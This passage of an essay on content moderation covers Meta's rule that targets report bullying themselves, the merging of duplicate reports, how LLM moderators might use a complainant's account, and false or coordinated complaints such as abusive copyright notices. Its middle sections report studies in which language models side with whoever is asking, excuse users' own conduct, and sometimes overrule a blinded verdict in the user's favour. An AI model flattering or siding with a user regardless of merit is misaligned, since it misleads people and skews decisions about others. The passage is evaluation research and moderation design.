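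However, her report might not have brought the video down. Meta said the specialist teams that review escalated cases would have kept it up as newsworthy even if it had broken a rule. Meta also thought the rule against calls for exclusion would not have applied, whoever reported the video, because nobody in it explicitly called for her to be excluded.

The members disagreed about Meta's separate policy on hate speech, which applies no matter who reports. The majority found no violation. In their view, the woman filming may have been rude, but she didn't call for anyone's removal, and the caption disregarded the other woman's gender identity without denying that transgender people exist. They considered access to women's bathrooms a matter of public debate, in which even offensive views deserve protection unless they make violence or discrimination likely and imminent.

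The minority thought the video broke the hate-speech rules in force when it was posted, because the caption treated transgender identity as a delusion and the video as a whole was intended to exclude transgender women. They regarded the confrontation itself as harassment and an invasion of privacy. Given the worsening violence against transgender people and the influence of the account that shared the video, they believed only removal would prevent harm. All members agreed that the video complied with the hate-speech policy as Meta rewrote it in January 2025, but the minority thought the new policy fell short of Meta's human-rights responsibilities.

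In the companion case, about the transgender runner, the self-reporting requirement was different because she was under 18. If Meta had classed her as an involuntary public figure, the caption calling her a "boy who thinks he's a girl" would have broken its policy even without a report from her. Tech Policy Press' *Will the Oversight Board Finally Get Meta to Enforce Its Own Policies* treated her as an involuntary public figure and concluded that the policy should apply. Meta classed her as a voluntary public figure, so the policy would not have protected her even if she had reported the caption.

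Outside groups disagreed about the cases before the Board decided them. The Future of Free Speech (2024), which campaigns for free expression, agreed with Meta's decisions and urged the Board to consider the importance of open debate on controversial issues. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, called the Board's use of the word "debate" in the cases' title unfortunate.

### What a report shows, and what silence doesn't

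The main argument for requiring a report from the target is that outsiders often can't distinguish bullying from friendship. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes bullying as "highly personal by nature" and therefore hard to detect automatically. In its June 2025 reply to the Oversight Board, Meta gave banter among friends as an example of what it wants to allow. A self-report clause would let the gay members of the forum keep greeting each other with a slur until one of them reported a greeting aimed at him.

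The requirement also stops bystanders from using the bullying rules against people they disagree with. The risk is real, since Enock and colleagues found that people are more willing to flag abuse of their own side. The Board's majority worried that bullying rules could also catch satire, jokes people make about themselves and culturally specific speech. They thought self-reporting was an appropriate way to check that the target feels attacked, although the tools for it are limited.

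But the requirement burdens the target, who has to discover the post, probably look at it again, and report it. The whole Board was concerned about this, including the members who supported keeping the video up. It also warned that the burden could grow, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it would cut back automated detection of less severe violations.

A report is good evidence that the target minds, but silence can be very poor evidence that she doesn't. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 people shown in videos like this one would feel harassed, 40% of those 900 ever find out about the video, and half of those who find out report it. The platform receives 180 reports. Of the 820 people who stay silent, 720 would feel harassed. That is 88%, barely lower than the 90% in the whole group. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most targets never see the post or don't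 report it.

This objection is serious if the requirement is meant to establish how the target feels, as Meta says it is. Other evidence should then count too, such as her replies in the video. Meta already considers such evidence under its Tier 1 rule against sexually harassing contact. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the company looks at whether the recipient reported the contact, expressed discomfort, asked the sender to stop or blocked him.

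The reporting requirement is easier to defend if its purpose is to give the target a choice. She may want the video to stay up so others can see how she was treated, or she may fear that a dispute over its removal would attract more attention. A moderator that infers her distress and removes the video makes a decision that should have been hers. But this defence works only if she knows about the video and can easily report it.

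### When a friend reports

Letting other people report for the target would relieve some of her burden. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had considered alternatives to self-reporting but that they risked over-enforcement. It would be difficult to define how close to the target a person must be to report for her, and to check what that person says.

The sexualised video shows what can go wrong without such an option. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it. One told the Oversight Board that the video was AI-generated, that it impersonated a friend without her consent, and that the friend had already closed her account.

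Meta's rule on intimate imagery requires some sign that the person shown did not consent. This can be a vengeful caption, confirmation from the police or the news media, or a report from the person shown or someone with the same name. A friend's report doesn't count, because Meta can't reliably tell whether the friend has permission, and a false report could take down an image that a consenting adult chose to share. In one case before the Oversight Board, Meta said that an AI-generated video impersonating a woman would have broken the rule if she had reported it. The Board ordered the video's removal anyway because it considered AI-generated impersonation of this kind non-consensual by default.

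That reasoning suits sexual deepfakes better than insults. Hardly anyone would want a stranger to circulate a fake video of them in their underwear, so a moderator can reasonably presume that the target objects, but it can't presume this about a nickname.

### How merging reports can lose the one that counts

Even if the target reports a post, that report may not reach a reviewer. When several people report the same post, Meta's software merges the reports and selects one to represent them all, so that reviewers don't reach different decisions about the same content. This is sensible for most rules, because who reports a death threat doesn't change whether it is one. Under a self-report clause, however, a report from the target and a report from someone else can require opposite decisions about the same post.

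Suppose the woman in the bathroom video had been the tenth person to report it, and the software had picked one of the ten reports at random. There would have been a 90% chance that the reviewer saw a stranger's report and found no violation. That decision would have been wrong even though the reviewer had applied the policy correctly to the information available.

Meta told the Oversight Board that when people report a post at different times, human reviewers look at it more than once before the system starts automatically marking it as non-violating. Reviewers also re-examine frequently reported posts at set intervals. This gives the target more than one chance, but it helps her least if she reports late. If, for example, reviewers handle the first three reports and software closes the rest, a target who reports tenth has to wait for the next periodic review. Strangers who report the post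 out of sympathy use up the early reviews, which makes it less likely that a person will read her report.

### Two remedies that Meta has not delivered

The Board recommended that Meta let users designate connected accounts that could report on their behalf when a rule requires a self-report. The Board also recommended that, when Meta merges reports, it select the one most likely to come from the target.

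Connected accounts would answer part of Meta's objection, because each user would name the people she trusts and the company wouldn't have to decide which relationships are close enough. Meta's policy already accepts reports from a target's "authorized representative" in some situations, such as when somebody sets up an unwanted page about her. But a designated friend could misjudge what she wants, and a controlling partner could pressure her into designating him. The system would also do little for people who have no account, including the woman whose friend reported the sexualised video, unless Meta let them name somebody in another way.

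Choosing the target's report from among duplicates seems easier to justify. The reviewer then learns that the target has reported, which the policy already requires, and the policy and who may invoke it stay the same. The difficulty is technical, because the software has to recognise the target. The Board also warned that any solution should account for possible harm to at-risk groups.

As of June 2026, Meta had delivered neither. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether connected accounts were feasible, and repeated that reporting on someone's behalf was technically difficult and open to abuse. It had moved the recommendation on duplicates from "assessing feasibility" to "implementing in part", but described the work as continuing "discovery". Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated on 5 June 2026, lists both as "assessing feasibility",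 so the apparent progress on duplicates may have been slight. The Board has since asked for connected accounts in cases of intimate imagery too.

### Two deepfakes in September 2026

A target's report can also fail when her identity is not in doubt. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerned a deepfake, an AI-generated video that made a Labour councillor in Scotland appear to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape.

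The councillor and another user reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems gave the post too low a priority for human review. Both appealed to Meta, and again nobody reviewed it. The other user then appealed to the Board, which ordered Meta to remove the video. The majority found that it was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought its real subject was the councillor's supposed views, and that political speech should be harder to remove.

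The Board also found that the bullying rules did not require removal, because the councillor was a public figure. Her report therefore had no special force under the policy, but it should still have drawn someone's attention to the video. A private adult could have had the same experience even under a rule that did depend on her report. The Board has asked Meta to prioritise AI-generated content when people report it, according to Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

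On the same day, the Board decided a case about a young woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Somebody had altered the footage so that she appeared to announce her appointment to an official health post and then give advice on healthy eating while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains why the company had left the video up. One rule Meta considered was its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery", which applies only when the target reports. Meta does not think this rule covers fabrications of what a person did. On that reading, a report from the campaigner herself would have met the reporting requirement, but the video would still have fallen outside the rule. The Board overturned Meta's decision in this case as well.

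### What the model needs to know about the reporter

An LLM moderator that receives only Meta's policy and the bathroom video can't apply Tier 3 correctly except by luck. Labeling the video as violating ignores the requirement that the woman report it, while labeling it as permitted assumes that she didn't. The prompt must therefore include whether the target has reported the post, and it should allow "unknown", which calls for a check rather than a decision.

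A platform could also have ordinary software check whether the target reported the post. The model would assign the post one of three labels based only on its content, and the software would combine that label with a list of everyone who had reported the post.

| The model's label | Reported by the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violates whoever reports it | Yes or no | Remove |
| Violates only if the target reports it | No | Leave up and keep the label on file |
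| Violates only if the target reports it | Yes | Remove |
| Permitted | Yes or no | Leave up |

Under Meta's reading of its bullying policy, the bathroom video would get the second label, leaving aside any exception for newsworthiness. If nine strangers reported it, it would stay up. If the woman then reported it, the software would find the label and act on it, however many earlier reports it had merged. With only two labels, the platform would store the video as "permitted", and her report would look like the tenth complaint about a post reviewers had already cleared.

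This arrangement depends on recognising the target. The software shouldn't rely on the text of the report, because anybody can write "I am the woman in this video". It could check whether the post tags or names the reporter's account, or ask for proof when the result would be serious. The Grandma post is harder because it names nobody. The model could read the thread and identify which member "Grandma" refers to before it learns who complained, and the software could then check whether that member is the reporter. If the friend reported the post first, the forum could message the target and ask whether she wanted to report it too. That would satisfy the rule without giving the friend authority to speak for her.

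The correct decision also depends on the target's age and whether they are a public figure. Under Meta's policy, the same caption can be a violation if it is about a private minor, a violation only on request if it is about a private adult, and permitted if it is about an adult celebrity. A model can't reliably infer someone's age or fame from a post. The councillor's case shows that even the published definition of a public figure may not be enough, since it mentions state and national officials but not local ones. She presumably counted as a public figure because of news coverage, which a moderator would have to look up.

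The model can't determine from this information whether a joke about a map mocks a memory illness. It still needs the facts in the target's account, which the forum could pass on separately from the fact that she reported the post. The model would then receive the eleven earlier posts and her statement that she is ill, while the software would record that she wanted the twelfth post removed.

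## Whether a complaint sways the model

The target's statement can change an LLM moderator's label in two ways. It may provide relevant information, such as that she has a memory illness, or it may simply incline the model to take her side. Researchers call the second tendency sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with the person addressing it, or avoids criticizing that person, regardless of the merits. The label alone doesn't show which has happened, because the Grandma post is removed either way.

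Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, turn this distinction into two requirements for training a model. The model's answer should stay the same when someone merely presses it to agree, and should change when the evidence does. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give way may also stop revising its answers when it has good reason to. A moderator that ignored every complaint would pass any test for sycophancy, but a complaint from the target would have no effect on its decision.

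### The same dispute with the labels swapped

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested two models on 60 disputes, over such things as an overhanging tree, a loan or the washing-up. Each dispute came with two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view, and the model always read both in full. One account had the label "my side" and the other "their side", and the model had to say in one word whether it sided with the user or the other party. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. Since the accounts themselves hadn't changed, a model that judged only the dispute would favour the same account both times. (They also reversed the order of the accounts and averaged the results.)

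Their measure can detect a bias even when the answer stays the same. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a score, called a logit. The gap between two scores gives the odds of one word against the other:

Odds of "You" against "Them" = e^(score for "You" − score for "Them"), where e is about 2.72.

A gap of zero means even odds, and each further point multiplies the odds by 2.72.

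Labelling an account as the user's own moved GPT-4.1 towards it by an average of 9.34 points, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B by 16.10. These shifts multiply the odds by about 11,000 and almost 10 million. If GPT-4.1 had no preference between two accounts on their merits, and the label moved it from 4.67 points against an account to 4.67 points in favour, whichever party was asking would have a 99% chance of winning.

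But a large shift doesn't always reverse a verdict. If the label cut one account's lead from 15 points to 6, the model would still choose that account more than 99% of the time. The label therefore matters most in close disputes, and disputes over contested harms are often close. The average also hides differences between cases. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

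### Why telling the model to be fair doesn't work

Instructing a model not to take sides doesn't reliably remove its bias. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user by an average of 5.94 points, meaning that an account's odds fell by a factor of about 380 when it was the user's. Two gentler instructions, to ignore which party was the user and to answer as if it didn't know, reduced GPT-4.1's bias but didn't remove it. Qwen remained strongly biased in the user's favour under all three instructions. A forum that adds "do not favour the complainant" to its prompt could therefore make its moderator unfair to complainants, and wouldn't notice without testing.

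The researchers found a similar problem in decisions such as loans and promotions. When the prompt mentioned a person's race and gender, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 points from those it gave without that information. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing them increased the difference to 9.24 points. Showing it a redacted version later in the same conversation didn't bring its answers closer either. These models evidently couldn't disregard part of their input on request.

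Blinding instead removes the information about which side is the user's. For the disputes, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then put the question to a fresh copy of the model, without the original conversation, so that copy could not favour the user.

Some bias remained because the researchers returned the blinded verdict to the original model, whose input still showed which side was the user's, and let it make the final decision. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. This bias was much smaller than under any of the instructions, but still statistically significant. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models did overrule the blinded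 verdict selectively, but that is a strong description of a gap of five to seven percentage points.

A forum can skip that last step. Its software writes the prompt, so it can send the model the blinded version and act on the answer directly. It shouldn't leave the blinding to the model. When the researchers let the models choose whether to consult a fresh copy, they rarely did so in these disputes, and they often gave the copy too little information.

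### Leniency towards the speaker

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge people more gently when those people are the user. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first commented on each post as the story of an unnamed narrator, then received the same text as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of the critical judgements it had made of the narrators, Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3%, and the other five models fell in between. The models much less often criticised a user after not criticising the narrator of the same post, and Claude never did.

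The researchers then told the models that the user had recently been in a particular mood, which noticeably increased the share of criticism most of them withheld. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness had the largest average effect, at 12.9 points, followed by distress at 10.3. Joy added 7.8, so part of the effect may come from mentioning any feeling. Claude reacted more strongly when users described their feelings themselves than when a background note reported them.

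However, the two settings differed in more than who was speaking. The first asked the model to evaluate the narrator and the second added no question to the post, so a model might have withheld a verdict in the second because nobody had asked for one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) removed the instruction to give a verdict, and the share of answers that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, although the narrator spoke in the first person throughout. An LLM moderator is always instructed to choose a label, so it would probably withhold judgment less often than the models in Li and colleagues' experiment.

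These figures also measure leniency towards the user's own conduct, not belief in a complaint. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the same thing, and found that eleven models cleared the user in 51% of cases where Reddit's readers had found the user at fault. The target of the Grandma post wants the moderator to condemn somebody else, not to excuse her, and a model that is reluctant to criticise the user may or may not be quick to criticise someone absent. The findings apply more directly to the man who wrote the post, who would be defending his own conduct if the forum let him argue with the model.

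Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested a situation closer to a complaint, in which both parties to a conflict tell the story. They took 1,000 pairs of stories from *ELEPHANT*, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, and asked four recent models whether each narrator was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found neither narrator at fault in 82.3% of the pairs. Some of those answers may be defensible, since the models had only two options and couldn't say that nobody was at fault. If the target and the author each described their dispute to such a model separately, it might well side with both.

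That figure comes from the developer interface. The rate in DeepSeek's consumer chatbot was 43.0%, while ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both narrators 24.2 percentage points more often in its consumer version. A forum should therefore test the model through the interface its moderation software will use.

### What a statement does to a verdict

A complaint could also count against the person who makes it. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, it made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, became milder in 8% of its decisions and harsher in 14%, while Gemini 3 Flash became milder in 15% and harsher in 5%. In their written reasons, the models sometimes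 treated remorse as an admission or strong feeling as a sign of inconsistency.

Wu's results concern defendants rather than complainants, and they can't show what changed a verdict because the statements mixed facts, excuses and feelings. They do suggest that a heartfelt account won't always help the person who gives it, just as sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's experiment.

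Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the effect of individual sentences by adding one to each Reddit story. When the narrator added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", models blamed the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often. Sentences such as "They've done this kind of thing before" were the most effective at shifting blame to the other person. The target tells the forum almost exactly this about the eleven earlier posts. The researchers acknowledge that a model might be right to change its verdict, since a pattern of behaviour is relevant, or might merely be responding to a persuasive phrase. Nobody could check the claim on Reddit, but the forum can check it against the earlier posts.

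Relevant history helps only if the model can use it. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) wrote simulated conversations between friends, relatives and partners, each with two possible backstories. In one example, a mother tells her daughter to spend more time at home with her, which sounds controlling after one backstory and sad after the other. The 91 human participants judged a character's remarks more harshly when the backstory made that character look bad.

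Three models then predicted which remarks people would find problematic. Adding an unfavourable backstory to the conversation raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 43% to 46%, but lowered Llama 4's from 53% to 37% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45% to 37%. Newer models may well do better, but the forum can't assume that adding the target's history to the prompt will improve the decision.

### The missing experiment

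No published experiment appears to have added a complainant's statement to a moderation prompt and measured how the labels changed. Shen and colleagues added history, but a neutral narrator supplied it and nobody asked for a post to be removed. Wu compared verdicts with and without a statement, but the statement came from the accused.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect several hundred posts with their threads and have an LLM moderator judge each post under the same policy with four different inputs:

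- **No account.** The model receives only the policy, the post and the thread.
- **A factual account.** The target of the Grandma post writes that she has a memory illness, that she told the forum about it in March, and that the author's earlier posts joked about lost keys and forgotten names.
- **An emotional account.** She writes that she cried when she read the post and can't bear to visit the forum any more, but adds no facts about what it means.
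- **A false account.** She writes that the author called her demented earlier in the thread, which the thread shows he didn't.

The false account has to contradict something in the prompt. Otherwise, even an excellent moderator couldn't tell it from a true one, and the model's result would depend on luck.

Suppose every post, like the Grandma post, looks harmless until you know the facts in the factual account. The table shows how often three imaginary moderators might label these posts as violating.

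| Moderator | No account | Factual account | Emotional account | False account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores complaints | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sides with the complainant | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Weighs the account as evidence | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Researchers who test only true complaints cannot tell the second and third moderators apart, and neither can a forum that tries out its system on a few genuine cases. Real models would presumably fall somewhere between the three. If the policy banned degrading members, instead of banning mockery of their health, the emotional account could reasonably make a small difference.

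Researchers would have to separate these effects from chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models gave contradictory answers in 4% to 13% of cases when asked the same question again. Suppose a moderator changes 8% of its labels on a second reading of 400 posts, or 32 labels. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change will usually be at most 11 posts (two standard deviations, 2 × √32 ≈ 11), or about three percentage points. A larger net change after adding an account would be hard to attribute to chance.

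The experiment should also present each account both as the words of the person addressing the model and as a report about a third party. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) uses a similar comparison for factual questions, posing them as a bet either between the user and a friend or between two friends. Three kinds of account in two forms, plus a version with no account, would require seven judgements per post. Judging every version of 400 posts twice would take 5,600 decisions, far fewer than the 432,000 in Wu's study.

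### What to put in the prompt

Until somebody runs it, a forum has to design its prompt from the neighbouring evidence.

The complainant should appear to the model as a third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested models on opinions presented either in the user's own voice or as someone else's, such as a professor's. The first-person version produced more sycophancy, according to the summary in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). Pasting a report into a prompt already puts some distance between the complainant and the model, but there is none when she complains directly to the chatbot that decides the case.

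The third person isn't neutral either. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the Reddit stories in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. Most of this may be due to the rewriting itself, since a first-person rewrite without the forum's jargon changed 21.3%. But the third-person retellings also tended to shift verdicts towards blaming both parties or neither, which on the forum could favour the author. It is probably safest to present both people in the same way, as "Member D" and "Member Q". The letters don't hide which of them wants the post removed, so this blinding is weaker than in Christian and Mazor's experiment, where neither account had to be a complaint.

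The forum should also give the model the poster's account. Whoever wrote the Grandma post may be able to show that the joke was about threads in the wrong section, which the target is unlikely to mention. According to *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models more often accept an argument when a user raises it as an objection to their earlier answer than when they see both positions at once. The forum should therefore collect both accounts before asking for a verdict, then ask twice, reversing the order of the accounts the second time. This won't remove the bias by itself, since Christian and Mazor's models were biased even though they always had both accounts. Collecting both accounts also takes time and reveals to the poster that somebody has complained, so it suits a map joke better than a threat.

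Before the model judges anything, the forum should extract the facts that it can check. One call to a model could turn the target's report into a list of claims, and software could compare them with the forum's records. A separate call, in a fresh conversation, would then decide. For the Grandma post, it might receive the clause, the post, the eleven earlier posts with their dates, and these statements:

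- Member D told the forum about a memory illness in March (confirmed).
- Member Q replied to that message (confirmed).
- Member D says that people with her illness get lost, and that the map refers to this.
- Member Q says that the map refers to threads posted in the wrong section.

This keeps the target's explanation of the joke while leaving out most of the language that might sway the model without informing it. If the policy makes her feelings relevant, one more line can state that she felt humiliated. The extraction can drop a crucial detail or invent one, so the forum should keep her original words for anyone who reviews the decision. Because a complaint is untrusted text, the software should mark it as material to assess rather than instructions to follow.

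Finally, the forum can have the model decide each case with and without the complainant's account. If the labels match, the complaint made no difference. If they don't, the software can remove one statement at a time and check when the label changes back. If the decision depends on Member Q's reply in March, the forum can give both members that reason. A decision that depends on the word "humiliated", under a clause about mockery, probably needs a person to review it. If the labels differed in a quarter of 200 monthly reports, somebody would have 50 cases to read each month, a few of which would differ only by chance.

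The model's written reasons can't replace this comparison, because they can sound balanced even when the verdict is one-sided. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports a small test on ambiguous social situations in which 63 of 72 answers used cautious words such as "maybe" but were still built around a single favoured reading.

### When identity matters

Hiding who is asking from the model works well in a dispute between roommates over the washing-up, because the answer shouldn't depend on which roommate asks. But moderation decisions often depend on who the people are. Some rules require the target to report the abuse personally, and whether a slur is being reclaimed depends on who is using it. If the forum hid all personal information, it would also hide the target's illness.

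Information about a group can also help a model recognise abuse. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.0 Flash played annotators from different backgrounds. The model identified hate speech against six minority groups more accurately when it played a member of the targeted group than when it played an outsider. The experiment varied the perspective that the prompt gave the model, so it doesn't show that a model should believe complainants from those groups more readily. But a moderator might miss more abuse if its prompt doesn't mention the group.

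The forum should therefore hide from the model who is speaking, but keep the facts about people that the policy makes relevant. Software can supply these as short entries, such as "Member D is the target" or "Member Q has told the forum that he is gay". Names, popularity and years of membership can be left out, because the health clause doesn't mention them. If the model needs to know that Member D is ill in order to understand the joke, that fact may also bias the model in her favor, and no choice of labels can provide the fact without that risk. The forum can still measure the bias by giving the model two versions of a harmless post about her, one that mentions her illness and one that doesn't.

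## False and coordinated complaints

The target of the Grandma post may be mistaken about the joke, but she believes what she writes. A forum that listens to complaints will also hear from people who don't believe their own complaints. The more weight the forum gives to complaints, the more these people can achieve with false ones.

### What an account is worth when people fake it

Suppose that users report 1,000 posts, with the same proportions as in the earlier example of the map joke. Of these posts, 200 violate the forum's policy. Users include a detailed account with 180 of the violating posts (90%) and 240 of the others (30%). A detailed account then raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 43%.

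Now suppose that people who want permitted posts removed learn to write such accounts, and the 30% becomes 60%. There are still 180 accounts of real violations, but now there are 480 of permitted posts, and the probability falls to 27%. The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds:

Odds of a violation, given an account = odds before reading it × (share of violating posts with an account ÷ share of permitted posts with one)

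The odds that a post breaks the rules start at 1 to 4. Before the faking, 90% of prohibited posts and 30% of permitted ones come with an account, so an account multiplies the odds by 3 (90 ÷ 30). Faking raises the share of permitted posts with an account to 60%, and an account then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60). If that share reached 90%, an account wouldn't change the odds.

Faked accounts make honest complaints less effective. Suppose the forum removes a post when it thinks a violation is at least one-third likely. Before the faking, a detailed account was enough to get a post removed, but now it isn't, even though honest complainants write exactly what they wrote before. If the forum doesn't notice the change and keeps removing every post that comes with a detailed account, it wrongly removes 480 posts instead of 240.

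Facts that the forum can check lose less of their value as evidence when complainants lie. A liar can claim that there were eleven earlier jokes about lost keys, but he can't easily add them to the forum's records. If the records support 80% of the accounts of real violations and 10% of the rest, 144 true accounts and 48 false ones pass the check, so a post whose complaint passes has a 75% chance of being a real violation. A determined liar could still accuse someone whose old jokes happen to fit his story.

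With a language model, writing a detailed account takes almost no effort. The best evidence that complainants already use the models this way comes from copyright. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from the company behind WordPress.com, describes firms that send AI-generated copyright notices in bulk. In the second half of 2025, Automattic had to process 838 notices it could not act on from a single firm, which kept complaining about material that Automattic didn't host, possibly because its clients paid by the report. Those notices were easy to refute because there was nothing at the address, but a made-up story about a memory illness would be much harder to catch.

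Some evidence also suggests that detailed reports succeed more often. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, compared publishers who valued reports with supporting context against publishers who preferred bare links. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts for the first group and 12.7% for the second. Only three of the 14 teams that answered the researchers wanted bare links, and the groups may have differed in other ways, so the detail may not have caused the difference. But if complainants come to believe that detail helps, they will add details whether or not those details are true.

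### Copyright's long experiment

US copyright law has encouraged online services to defer to complainants since 1998. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a service can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material when a copyright holder sends a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the alleged copy, and state that the complaint is in good faith. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, after which the service may restore it unless the complainant goes to court.

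A service may reject a bad notice, so this isn't complete deference. But it risks a ruinous lawsuit if it rejects a good notice, and usually risks very little if it obeys a bad one. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and senders of notices. The services generally said they removed material when in doubt.

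The researchers also checked how often the complaints were sound. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from 108 million removal requests in a public archive, covering six months of 2013. With a team of law students, they compared the work named in each request with the page it targeted. In 4.2% of the requests, the two plainly didn't match. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Some senders were still reporting links to file-sharing sites that had shut down the year before.

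Altogether, 28.4% of the requests were questionable in some way. Many of these may still have been justified, because the figure includes requests that didn't clearly identify the material, and 7.3% where the use might have been lawful but the researchers couldn't fully assess it. Nearly all of the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, so the sample is better evidence of careless complaining than of lying.

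Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the headline figure is based mainly on notices to Google and can't support a claim about all takedown requests. That is correct, and Urban and colleagues make the same point about their data. Google helped fund the work, although the researchers report that no funder directed it or saw the results in advance. The study's error rate is probably too low. In 26% of cases the material had disappeared before anyone could examine it, and the team assumed that these requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google had also withheld some of the requests it had rejected.

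### A form that people use for everything

In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, most came from individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% were questionable. One woman, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent more than half of the sample. Without her requests, the questionable share was 36.8%. She complained mostly about message-board threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening, and none of her requests in the sample was really about copyright. Over the six months, she sent Google nearly a million requests, most of them under another legal category.

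Miller may well have been a victim of harassment. Urban and colleagues call her complaints potentially sympathetic, though they couldn't tell exactly what the dispute was about. She seems to have used the copyright form because it offered a way to get posts removed. Other people did the same on a smaller scale. In 6.1% of the remaining requests, people raised privacy concerns, typically because they appeared in a photograph and wanted it removed.

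If a forum deferred to complainants under one clause but not others, members would bring unrelated grievances under that clause. For example, if the target's word settled whether a post mocked her health, members with a grievance about politics or an old feud would start to describe it as a matter of health. Some would be lying, but others would just be using the only kind of complaint that worked. The forum could not use the number of complaints to measure how much mockery of illness it had.

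YouTube has published newer figures that separate deliberate abuse from honest mistakes. They cover copyright removal requests from the second half of 2023 and group the results by the tool the complainant used. Anyone can use the public form, but access to the other two tools is limited.

| Tool | Removed | Rejected as abuse | Rejected as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% |
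| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% |

"Abuse" here means that YouTube's reviewers thought someone had probably made a false ownership claim on purpose. These claimants included people impersonating celebrities, creators trying to remove a competitor's video, and "reputation managers" who, like Miller, used copyright claims against content they considered defamatory. "Invalid" requests were incomplete or about something other than copyright.

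The abuse rate on the public form has fallen from 8.6% in early 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, but it was still above 6% in 2025. These rates count only the abuse that reviewers caught, since a false claim that fooled them appears in the table as "removed". Even 6% is a lot of work on a large platform. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that 308,556 people made just over three million claims through the form in 2024, so 6% would be about 180,000 abusive claims.

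Complainants who use a restricted tool have more to lose if they lie, which probably explains much of the difference between the tools. But mistakes by trusted complainants do more harm. YouTube's Content ID system, which is open only to selected rightsholders, automatically matches uploads against files that they supply. A news channel once supplied public-domain footage from NASA, which led to claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own.

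People now review few of these complaints. Google Search handled more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, more than twenty times the annual rate in the 2013 archive. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* attributes 3.2 billion of them to one sender, Link-Busters, and presumes that Google's software approves most requests unless something is clearly wrong. An LLM moderator could examine each complaint more closely than this software does. It could easily have noticed that *The House of Usher* isn't a song, but it could not have known who owned a home video.

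### Many complaints against one person

A false complaint usually removes a single post, but repeated complaints can get a whole account suspended. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026), a report based on BBC interviews, describes criminals who pose as copyright holders and file complaints against an Instagram account until Meta suspends it. They then contact the owner on another service, such as Telegram, and demand money to withdraw the complaints. One man, who ran an account about history, paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he thought Meta would take weeks to help him. The scammers immediately targeted him again.

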